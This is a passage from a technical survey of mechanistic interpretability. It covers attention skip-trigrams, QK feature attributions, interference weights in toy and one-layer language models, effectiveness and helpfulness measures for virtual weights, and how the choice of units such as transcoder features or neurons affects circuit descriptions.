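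One of Elhage's co-authors replied that skip-trigrams were still the right unit, as long as one remembers that they compete. He compared them to proteins, which a table of binding affinities describes correctly even though a protein with a high affinity can block one with a lower affinity. He said he had known about the competition but had not realised that it could produce behaviour like Shlegeris's example. He also defended the aim of covering every input, because an explanation tied to a narrow set of data may fail outside it. Another commenter agreed that one-layer models do more than skip-trigrams and suggested that a skip-trigram might also weaken with distance, or that a head might respond differently when the same earlier word occurs several times.

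The mathematical objection is correct, and the reply doesn't dispute it. But the two heads in the example still have an input-independent description, because the table above and the softmax rule together describe them on every string. Understanding each entry separately would have made billions of entries manageable, but the example shows that this doesn't work. It is less clear how far trained one-layer models depart from skip-trigrams. Participants in a Redwood research programme looked into this, and Shlegeris summarised their finding by saying that the skip-trigram description fits "somewhat but not excellently". A commenter on *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* speculated that the skip-trigram picture misled researchers in a later study of toy models.

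### Explaining attention on one prompt

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied the sum over feature pairs to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They call each term a QK attribution. For a given head and two given positions, they rank the terms by size to see which features interact. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the attribution graph, to find which heads are worth explaining.

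To make this second calculation feasible, they had to replace the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then spans a single layer and cannot run through a chain of heads, which removes the exponential number of routes. But the graph also loses the linear connections through MLPs that transcoders provide, and the researchers acknowledge that the resulting edges may be highly specific to the prompt.

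For "Aunt Sally", the attributions showed two overlapping heuristics. The relevant heads attend to any name, and specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the part of the calculation that determines where these heads attend. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough, so they suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

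In the multiple-choice example, the heads generally tend to attend to "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening these features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. These results supply the step that the frozen graph left out. It remained unclear how the model computes the "correct answer" features, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

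Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers the yes-or-no question of whether a banana is yellow. They found "concordance heads", which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance heads", which do so when they clash. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one instead. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' queries was enough to change the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23.

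These results hold for one prompt at a time. Each pair has a fixed weight, but the activations on the prompt determine which pairs reach the top of the list. Kamath and colleagues name heads by what they do on the prompt under study and don't generally expect them to do only that on other prompts. The list also explains only one position's score, not the scores of the other positions it competes with. Negative terms and terms for other positions are available, but the researchers have to look through them by hand.

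One piece of their evidence does come from the weights alone, so it doesn't depend on any prompt or choice of features. The eigenvalues of the matrix that combines a head's $W_Q$ and $W_K$ tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. Roughly, a positive eigenvalue means that attention rises when both positions contain the same direction. This fits the interpretation, but it doesn't show which properties the heads compare.

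Other researchers have since added attention to circuit tracing in different ways. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University replaces both the attention layers and the MLPs with interpretable parts, according to *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools. The site can draw the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

### From one prompt to a general rule

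Explanations of single prompts can together suggest a wrong rule. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and one early head attends from the second to the first. On individual examples, the top feature pairs consist of a feature for the current token being "1" and a feature for the current token being the relevant suffix, which suggests that the head handles all thousand years. When the researchers tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. This cut-off had not been apparent from the attention patterns or the attributions.

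This head also does two unrelated jobs, linking the pieces of long words and helping to compute the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues think the head that selects multiple-choice answers, by contrast, probably does one thing. None of its top examples across ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. It seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, including in sentiment classification and in dialogue. The features involved in these cases don't overlap, and the multiple-choice query feature is never active together with the sentiment key feature. But when the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights, it ended up close to other features for relevant content, although the features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream. They aren't fully convinced that the head does one thing, because they have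 no description precise enough to test against new examples.

They found a precise rule for part of a third head's behaviour, which is that it attends from a country to foreign cities more than to the country's own. They tested this on 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities were in one country when one of them was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. The head's weights fit this rule. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17, and the head's query and key matrices change this to −0.47. The rule was much harder to see on ordinary text. In one case the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", partly because an earlier head had placed features for Zambia there.

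Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for general rules directly in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small and tried to describe each output feature by rules about earlier features. To avoid ranking every pair of query and key features, they kept the 100 key features that most promote each output feature and, for each of these, the 100 query features that most attend to it, which leaves 10,000 pairs per output feature. For one feature in the first layer, a single rule explains most of its behaviour: the feature is active when "then" follows an earlier "If".

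They found that around 100 such rules describe most features well, though the results were worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy, since the rules only had to separate a feature's 100 strongest activations from 100 texts on which it was inactive. Ranking the rules by their effect on a small training set also identified more of the activations with fewer rules than ranking by weights alone, so the shortest descriptions still used data.

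Friedman and colleagues also looked for the kind of competition that Shlegeris described. In an "absence rule", a second key feature attracts more attention than the first and suppresses the output feature. For example, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" might promote "English", unless the city is Montreal. More than a quarter of the features in the first layer had such a rule. They also isolated a few counting rules, in which the outcome depends on which of two patterns occurs more often. Competition is therefore common in at least one real model, and a list of skip-trigrams would leave it out. Reading the weights has an advantage here over studying examples that activate a feature, because an absence rule operates when the feature is inactive and is hard to notice in those examples.

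Others have tried to shrink the table of feature pairs. *Attention feature tables in Gemma 2 residual streams* uses a dictionary of about 16,000 features to examine heads halfway through the model, which still leaves about 256 million pairs per head. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for a few low-dimensional subspaces in which queries and keys align. In large language models, they find interpretable subspaces for semantic categories and for binding, the linking of items that belong together. A short list of subspaces would be far easier to read than a table of pairs, if it covered most of what a head does.

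### Labels from weights alone

WeightLens, a method by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, labels transcoder features from their weights and shows how much can be learned without analysing attention. It works through the model layer by layer, so a feature can get candidate tokens from strongly connected features in earlier layers as well as from the embedding table.

WeightLens looks for tokens that activate a feature in any context, so it can label only features that respond to particular tokens. It found validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama the share drops in the middle layers, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues tentatively attribute to rotary position embeddings. For the features it can describe, its labels are about as clear as those made from activating texts, or clearer, but they score lower on purity,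 which measures whether a feature activates only on what its label describes. A feature with a validated token may therefore respond to other things too, and the percentages overstate how many features WeightLens fully describes.

For features that depend on context, the researchers used data again, through a companion method called CircuitLens. It takes texts that activate a feature, works out which earlier tokens contributed through attention heads, and hides the rest. It then groups the texts by the components that contributed, and a language model describes each group. One feature in the middle of Gemma-2-2B is active on words with no obvious connection. The contributing tokens show that these words refer to things already mentioned or marked as definite, for example by "the", "this" or "former". Finding this required a dataset, recorded attention weights and a second model to write the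 description, so the result is input-dependent.

### Features that matter when silent

WeightLens keeps only tokens that activate a feature, so its labels omit whatever switches the feature off. Inhibition is also a problem for methods that use data. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are inactive for familiar names. Suppose such a feature receives an input of 6 by default, and a "known name" feature connects to it with a fixed weight of −2. When the name is familiar, the "known name" feature has an activation of 4, so the total input is 6 − 8 = −2 and the "can't answer" feature is inactive. When the name is unfamiliar, the "known name" feature contributes nothing, so the total is 6 and the "can't answer" feature is active.

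The two features are never active together, so any method that multiplies the fixed weight by how often, or how strongly, they are active at the same time gives this connection a strength of zero. Yet the connection determines whether the model attempts an answer. Ameisen and colleagues found their missing features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and including every feature active on at least one of the two. That works if a researcher already suspects what to compare. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest disabling active features one at a time to see which inactive ones switch on. This would need less guesswork but would still start from particular prompts.

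The weights contain the −2 connection whatever the prompt. They also contain many strong connections between unrelated features that do nothing useful on real text. Keeping only connections between features that are active together is the obvious way to remove these, but it would also remove the −2 connection.

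## Connections in the weights that do no useful work

The strong connections between unrelated features are probably a side effect of superposition. Because features overlap, a connection that is useful for one feature also affects the features that overlap with it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) introduced the term "weight superposition" for this. The effect would occur even if researchers had a perfect list of features, because the features would still have to share the residual stream.

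### How connections come to overlap

Take again the five features spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane, each a vector of length 1, and suppose that the model only has to copy each feature to the next layer. Ideally it would have five connections of strength 1 and no others. But the copy has to pass through two dimensions. In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, a matrix $W$ compresses the features, its transpose expands them again, and a bias $b$ and a ReLU clean up the result:

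$$x' = ReLU(W^T W x + b)$$

The product $W^T W$ is a table of virtual weights between the five inputs and the five outputs. Each entry is the dot product of two feature directions, so it is 1 for a feature and itself, cos 72° = 0.309 for neighbours and cos 144° = −0.809 for the rest:

$$W^T W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309 \\ 0.309 & 1 & 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 \\ -0.809 & 0.309 & 1 & 0.309 & -0.809 \\ -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309 & 1 & 0.309 \\ 0.309 & -0.809 & -0.809 & 0.309 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

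With a bias of −0.309 on every output, the network does the following:

| Output | Only feature 1 active | Features 1 and 3 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.309 = 0.691 | 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 < 0, so 0 |
| 2 | 0.309 − 0.309 = 0 | 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309 |
| 3 | −0.809 − 0.309 < 0, so 0 | −0.809 + 1 − 0.309 < 0, so 0 |
| 4 | −0.809 − 0.309 < 0, so 0 | −0.809 + 0.309 − 0.309 < 0, so 0 |
| 5 | 0.309 − 0.309 = 0 | 0.309 − 0.809 − 0.309 < 0, so 0 |

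As before, a single feature comes through cleanly, while features 1 and 3 together produce only feature 2.

Twenty of the 25 virtual weights have no role in the copying. Through one of them, feature 1 suppresses feature 3 with a weight of −0.809, almost as strongly as any feature promotes itself. The network has no mechanism for choosing between these two features, but someone who read the table without knowing the task might infer one. The network can't remove the extra weights, because a table that passes through two dimensions has rank at most 2 and the ideal table has rank 5.

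The twenty weights have no effect on any output if features never occur together and no activation exceeds 1, because the bias and the ReLU then remove everything these weights add. If features 1 and 3 sometimes occur together, the same weights cause errors.

In a real model, connections usually run from one set of features to a different set. According to the 2023 note from Anthropic, the overlap between two such connections is the overlap of their sources multiplied by the overlap of their targets. Two connections whose sources overlap by 0.309 and whose targets overlap by 0.309 therefore interfere by about 0.095. They don't interfere at all if their sources are at right angles to each other, or if their targets are.

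The note also says that overlapping weights can sometimes help each other, whereas overlap between features always seemed harmful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes an exception for correlated features, which a network can arrange so that each one adds to the reconstruction of the others in proportion to the variance they share. Some of the weights outside the diagonal are then useful, so one can't assume that every weight caused by overlap is noise.

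### Two definitions and two toy models

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, examine what they call interference weights, the part of the virtual weights that is essentially noise. They describe the work as a very preliminary note and attach low confidence to all of it. They consider two definitions:

- Interference is the difference between the model's virtual weights and the ideal weights, roughly those the model would have if its features didn't need to share dimensions.
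- A virtual weight is interference if setting it to zero lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

The definitions mostly agree on the five-feature example. When features 1 and 3 are fully active, removing the 0.309 weight from feature 1 to feature 2 corrects output 2 from 0.309 to 0 and lowers the squared error by 0.095. When only feature 1 is active, removing its weight to itself raises the squared error from 0.095 to 1. The definitions disagree if overlap has shrunk a connection's weight from its ideal value of 1 to 0.7. The missing 0.3 is interference under the first definition, but the whole connection is real under the second because removing it would raise the loss.

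To see what interference looks like, Olah and his co-authors trained the toy network above with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each feature active 2% of the time. They trained a second copy from a different random start and compared the two. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in 2023 in the connections from features to output tokens in a one-layer language model, which suggests that real models have interference weights too. The similarity is limited evidence, though, because the researchers stopped training the toy network early to make the resemblance closer.

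Dropping every small weight would not leave only the useful ones, because interference weights can be just as large. This overlap in size had already appeared in the 2023 model, in a feature that detects base64, a way of writing binary data as text.

Olah and colleagues therefore built a second toy model with the same problem. It has 128 features in 16 dimensions and is trained to imitate a circuit $y = ReLU(Ax + v)$. In that circuit, features connect only within blocks of 16, and only about a tenth of the possible connections in each block exist, so about 205 of the 16,384 virtual weights are useful connections. Settings that made the toy model resemble real models were hard to find, and the resemblance did not last when training ran to convergence.

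A variant with correlated features helps explain why the strongest connections in a real model can look odd. It has two groups of 100 features, and each input activates features from only one group. The weights between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were very large and negative. Training does little to keep such weights small, because no training input activates the features at both ends.

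Researchers at Anthropic had seen something similar in an 18-layer model. They took 1,000 transcoder features, computed all their connections, and searched about 150 million tokens for cases where both ends of a connection were active. They found no such case for a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile. A larger search might have found some, so this doesn't prove that the weights are interference.

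Both definitions take too much computation to apply to every weight of a large model. The second, for example, requires measuring the loss separately for each weight. Olah and colleagues worry that a full account of a large model will need billions of features, and therefore at least $10^{18}$ connections. They write that interference weights may be "the fundamental bottleneck" for describing a model beyond single examples, and that avoiding them was the main reason to develop attribution graphs. A graph for one prompt omits the inactive features, which removes nearly all of the useless connections.

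### Weighting connections by how they are used

The data-weighted measures ERA and TWERA are a cheaper alternative. Expected residual attribution (ERA), which Anthropic's researchers adopted from Dunefsky and colleagues, averages what the source contributes to the target, counting only the positions where the target is active. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which they introduced themselves, gives more weight to positions where the target is strongly active, because weak activations are often polysemantic. For a source with activation $a_s$, a target with activation $a_t$ and a virtual weight $V$,

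$$ERA = E\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\, V, \qquad TWERA = \frac{E[a_t\, a_s]}{E[a_t]}\, V$$

where $E$ is the average over all positions in the text and $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 if the target is active and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose a target is active on 50 of 1,000 positions, with an activation of 6 on ten of them and 1 on the other forty. Source A has a virtual weight of 0.5 to the target, and it is active on the ten strong positions with an activation of 4. Its ERA is

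$$\frac{10 \times 4}{1000} \times 0.5 = 0.02$$

For TWERA, $E[a_t a_s]$ is 10 × 6 × 4 / 1000 = 0.24 and $E[a_t]$ is (60 + 40) / 1000 = 0.1, so the result is 2.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. The table adds three other sources for the same target:

| Source | Virtual weight | When the source is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | On the ten strong positions, at 4 | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| B | 5 | Never together with the target | 0 | 0 |
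| C | 0.02 | On all fifty of the target's positions, at 50 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| D | −2 | Only where it keeps the target inactive | 0 | 0 |

Both measures improve on the raw virtual weights by removing B, the large weight that does nothing. When Anthropic's researchers looked at the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games, many connected it to unrelated concepts. Sorting by TWERA removed many of these connections and kept sensible ones, such as the connection to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

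C's weight is 25 times smaller than A's, yet C scores higher on ERA and nearly the same on TWERA because its source is so active. In practice, many extremely small virtual weights have high TWERA values, so TWERA reorders the connections far more than it would if it only filtered out interference. D scores zero because both measures lose inhibition, as with the −2 connection that turns off the "can't answer" feature. Like the raw weights, both measures also leave out attention heads. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that TWERA is less reliable as a weight-based method because it depends on the dataset used to measure joint activity.

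Olah and colleagues tested four heuristics on their toy models: ERA, TWERA, the size of the raw weight, and how often both ends are active. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The heuristics looked much more promising when missed connections were weighted by their effect on the loss than when all real connections counted equally. Weighting by effect seems the right standard to me, since missing a trivial connection does little harm to a description.

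Arora, Acharya and colleagues (*Matryoshka attribution*, 2026) repeated the test on their own version of the second toy model, and all four heuristics did much worse than two alternatives. One alternative, Expected Gradients, estimates each weight's importance from the slope of the loss at random points between the weight being absent and present. The other uses gradient descent to learn a ranking of the weights that keeps the loss low however many of the top-ranked weights are kept. The learned ranking also ordered the interference weights by how helpful they were. The comparison covers only a toy model, and the researchers had to freeze the matrix that compresses the features to reproduce the toy model's behaviour reliably.

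They also criticise the standard used to judge the heuristics, which removes one weight at a time and so ignores how weights interact. In the five-feature example, features 1 and 3 each push feature 2 up by 0.309, and removing either weight is enough to correct the output. Each weight therefore gets credit for the full improvement of 0.095, although removing both helps no more than removing one.

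Compressed sensing, a set of mathematical techniques for recovering sparse signals from a few measurements, may not be able to recover the ideal weights from the observed ones. It works when the measurements are sums of the original values, and Olah and colleagues doubt that weights behave this way. If a model must multiply each of two features by 2, and stores them as the positive and negative halves of a single dimension, a weight of 2 is correct for both, whereas the sum of the two ideal weights would be 4. In such cases the observed weight is closer to the maximum of the ideal weights than to their sum.

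### Whether a description may leave interference out

Interference weights are noise with respect to the task, but they are part of the model. In the five-feature network, they make feature 2 appear when features 1 and 3 are active, so a description that left them out would be wrong about that input. One hypothesis is that they are a cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a network fail.

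Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers can quite likely ignore these weights, or at least that they matter much less than the real ones. The reasoning seems to be that a model's intended behaviour has to come from connections that training rewarded. But they aren't fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny. They add that it may be the pivotal question in whether a global analysis of models is possible.

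I share the doubt, mainly because the tests for interference only use data like the training data. Leaving out weights that do nothing on such data may be acceptable for finding out what goals a model has learned, but it is a poor basis for concluding that no strange prompt could make the model misbehave.

### A one-layer language model with every connection written out

Toy models can show that interference weights are possible, but a trained language model is better evidence. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies one small enough for the computationally demanding definition to be applied. The model has one layer, four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters, and was trained on English text and code. It has no layer normalisation, so every path through it is an exact product of matrices.

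They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out every connection between the model's units, which are 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions, the transcoder features and 4,096 output logits. The transcoder's errors are added back, so the expanded model gives exactly the same output as the original. The connections form six families, and "input" in the table means a token or a position:

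| Connection | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Current input to logit | 21.0 |
| Current input to feature | 21.0 |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 |
| Attended input to logit, through one of four heads | 83.9 |
| Attended input to feature, through one of four heads | 83.9 |
| Pair of inputs to an attention score, in one of four heads | 104.9 |

The model has about 331 million virtual weights in total, over 100 times its number of parameters. Such a small model is useful because its tokens and logits need no interpretation. If a weight from a token to a logit makes no sense, a badly extracted feature can't be the cause.

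One such weight appears when the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". The direct path from the current token favours "Mrs", the attention path favours "ely", and the MLP path favours "ATION". The model gets "E" right because all three paths give it a fairly high score. But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse. To the researchers' knowledge, it is the first interference weight identified in a trained transformer by its effect on the training loss.

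### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much removing the weight increases the loss on average, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. This is the second definition from the toy models, applied to real text.

For a weight $w$ that leads to the logit of token $j$, the effectiveness is

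$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, E\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the source's activation (1 or 0 for the current token) and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to $j$. The formula estimates the change in the output distribution in nats, the unit of loss when logarithms are natural. It explains how a large weight can be ineffective. A weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.00045 each time its source appears. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105, over 200 times as much. Other paths give "utions" such a low score after "IN" that its large weight hardly matters, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

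Helpfulness also depends on how often the token really comes next. Removing the weight changes the loss at one position by

$$\log\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if } j \text{ is the next token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $sw = 1$ and $p_j = 0.3$. Removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.21 if $j$ isn't the next token and raises it by 0.79 if it is. The weight is therefore helpful on average only if $j$ comes next more than about 21% of the time in these contexts. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a great deal of text to establish whether a weight helps on average. The researchers computed effectiveness for every weight over about 537 million tokens, but they could feasibly compute helpfulness only for selected weights and for randomly sampled ones, the latter over a billion tokens each.

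Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place, behind "T". The top of the list now consists of pronounceable upper-case continuations. Sorting by raw weight worked just as well for another part of the model, where a feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are very helpful. Raw weights are sometimes informative, but a reader can't tell from the weights alone when to trust them.

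Filtering by effectiveness doesn't remove all the harmful weights either. A feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages has its largest raw weights to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness ranks these weights lower, but the feature's most harmful weights stay mixed in with helpful ones. A weight has to be effective to do harm, so a measure that doesn't include the direction of the effect will leave some harmful weights in.

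The most informative example is a feature that activates on newlines in blocks of code. Its inputs from token position through the direct path and through attention almost cancel, and together they never supply more than about 30% of what the feature needs to activate. Yet its largest positive weights come from position, which on their own would suggest that it responds to where a token is. The newline token has only a weak positive weight, while other whitespace tokens have strongly negative ones.

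The actual mechanism combines two inputs. When the current token is a newline or another whitespace character, the heads attend to earlier tokens that are common in code, such as "public" and ");", which raises the feature's activation. Negative weights from the other whitespace tokens lower it again, so only newlines activate the feature. Sorting by effectiveness puts these negative weights near the top.

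ERA would have missed this inhibition. Turner and colleagues' score, effectiveness, captures it because they calculate what a feature's activation would be without the weight, even where the feature is inactive. For example, without the −2 connection, the "can't answer" feature would have an activation of 6 on a familiar name instead of 0 (if 6 passes its threshold), so effectiveness counts a change of 6. They consider effectiveness otherwise quite similar to ERA and TWERA, and they don't expect much from refining it further.

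### How many connections remain

For the model as a whole, the researchers sampled 1,111 weights from all six families, with more from the extremes of effectiveness. The least effective weights have almost no influence on the loss. Those in the middle of the range are a mix of helpful and harmful. The most effective sampled weights are all helpful, and the most effective helpful weight in each family is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. One would expect this pattern because training strongly corrects harmful weights that have a large effect, but only weakly corrects those that hardly change the output.

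They then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had held back:

| Weights removed | Weights left (millions) | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.07 |

For comparison, the complete model has a loss of 3.38, and guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens would give 8.32. Removing the smallest weights instead of the least effective ones gave far worse results at every level. So most of the 331 million connections can be removed with little increase in loss, but the remaining 50 million are still about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, significantly hurt performance.

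A better filter would not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. Some of the positive values could be due to chance, but tens of percent of the weights are helpful even when counting only those whose confidence interval excludes zero. A description that had to include every helpful connection would have tens of millions of entries for a one-layer model.

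That standard is stricter than necessary, because most helpful weights help very little. Turner and colleagues also estimated how many weights one would need to keep a given share of the total helpfulness in the sample. Keeping 90% would take only 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million. The 90% estimate is the study's most encouraging result, but nobody has built a model with only those weights. Choosing them would require measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million, which takes a lot of computation even for a model this small. The estimate also adds up effects measured one weight at a time, and the weights might help more or less in combination. Even if it worked, the reduced model would have nearly three times as many connections as the original model has parameters, so the gain would have to come from each connection being much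 easier to understand.

For these reasons the researchers call identifying interference "necessary but not sufficient" for reading a model's circuits from its weights. They attribute most of the problem to the units, because the same computation can need many connections between one set of units and few between another. For example, suppose any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can precede any of 1,000 tokens that begin one. Connecting the tokens directly takes a million weights, all of them helpful, so no filter should remove any. Connecting them through a single unit for "a word has just ended" takes only 1,000 weights into the unit and 1,000 out.

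The size of the model gives this view some support. All 331 million virtual weights are products of 2.9 million parameters, so they can't all be independent, and the tens of millions of helpful ones must contain a lot of repetition. But the study tried only one set of units, and the repetition doesn't have to follow categories that a person would recognise. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that several of their transcoder features are polysemantic and that the four attention heads probably are too. Even with better units, the competition between positions in the softmax would still need explaining. Turner and colleagues suggest using their two measures to recognise better units, since with the right units nearly all the connections should be ineffective or harmful, leaving a short list to interpret.

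## Which units a description should be written in

The number of connections in a description depends on the units it connects. Tens of millions of connections were helpful in the one-layer model, and Turner and colleagues attributed most of this density to their choice of units. A small matrix shows why the choice can matter.

### One computation, two sets of units

Take a matrix that adds two numbers and writes the total to both of its outputs:

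$$\begin{pmatrix} y_1 \\ y_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both inputs connect to both outputs, which makes four connections. Now describe the input by half the sum and half the difference of its entries, $s = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ and $d = (x_1 - x_2)/2$, and describe the output in the same way by $s'$ and $d'$. Because $y_1$ and $y_2$ both equal $x_1 + x_2$, the same matrix becomes

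$$\begin{pmatrix} s' \\ d' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} s \\ d \end{pmatrix}$$

Only one connection is left.

The new units don't suit every matrix. A matrix that doubles $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$ unchanged has two connections in the original units but four from $s$ and $d$ to $s'$ and $d'$. For any single matrix, singular value decomposition finds units in which each input connects to at most one output. But many matrices in a network act on the same vector, and units that simplify one can complicate the others.

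The nonlinear functions between the matrices restrict the choice further. ReLU acts on each entry separately, turning (1, −1) into (1, 0). This changes $s$, half the sum of the entries, from 0 to 0.5 and $d$, half their difference, from 1 to 0.5, so ReLU mixes $s$ and $d$. The combinations that make the matrix simple are therefore different units from the entries that make ReLU simple.

### Transcoder features

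Transcoders avoid this conflict by replacing the whole MLP, including its nonlinearity, with a substitute whose features are easier to interpret. The fixed weights between these features describe the replacement model, and they describe the original only if both models compute in the same way.

A substitute that matches the original's outputs on the training text may still compute a different function. Suppose the original computes $2x_1$ and the substitute computes $x_1 + x_2$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal throughout the training text, the outputs always match there. On a prompt where $x_1$ is 3 and $x_2$ is 0, however, the original gives 6 and the substitute gives 3. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a cross-layer transcoder with no error on its training data could still have learned a fundamentally different function.

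In practice, the transcoders' reconstructions have some error. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each position, and its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each position, and an error of 21.7%.

They also tested whether the original and the replacement respond similarly to the same change. They froze the attention patterns in both models and added the transcoder's errors back to the replacement, so the two agreed exactly at the start. They then changed the activations at one position in the same way in both models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew significantly over later layers.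 Transcoders with more features reconstruct the MLPs' outputs better, but on this test they were slightly worse at matching the direction of the effects and worse at matching their size. Adding features therefore doesn't necessarily bring the replacement's mechanism closer to the original's.

A cross-layer transcoder can also change the described order of steps in a computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders show a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder collapses these into features in layer 1, which makes the graph easier to read. But in the single-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph omits this interaction, so if the original model works this way, the graph is wrong about the mechanism even though it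 leads to the right answer.

Interventions on features are a weaker check than they might appear. When the attention patterns are frozen, a direct connection between two features will almost certainly pass, because the intervention measures the same fixed weights that the graph uses. Only the effects further downstream really test the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found that switching a feature off was often not enough to change the model's output, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms only partly.

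Some of the fixed weights still give sensible results. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's "harmful requests" features take input from features for many specific categories of harm. Such a result is a hypothesis about the original model across many prompts, but researchers have to test it on that model before relying on it.

### Feature splitting

An input-independent description also needs units at the right level of generality. Ameisen and colleagues label many features "say X" because they promote a particular next word. To check one such label, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Features from larger transcoders were generally active on fewer prompts.

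This is an example of feature splitting, in which a dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrower ones. Each narrow feature may still be interpretable. For instance, one might represent a particular kind of context that calls for "during". But a rule that needs only one connection with a general feature needs a separate connection for each narrow feature, and the description must also specify when each one applies. In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. The general feature might then represent US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

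Smaller transcoders would have more general features but capture less of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group related features by hand into "supernodes". They concede that this takes a lot of work, probably loses information and makes it hard to study whether a mechanism generalises, because different members of a group may be active on different prompts. A supernode also groups features by the property that matters on one prompt, so it is not a unit of a global description. On the acronym prompt, for example, they grouped three "digital" features only because the word begins with D.

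### Neurons

Neurons belong to the original model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error, and their number doesn't depend on a researcher's choice of dictionary size. Researchers looked for other units because neurons are often polysemantic and circuits made of neurons seemed too large. Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoder features with neurons after setting weak activations to zero, since a neuron's strong activations are easier to interpret. Transcoders did substantially better on all the study's measures.

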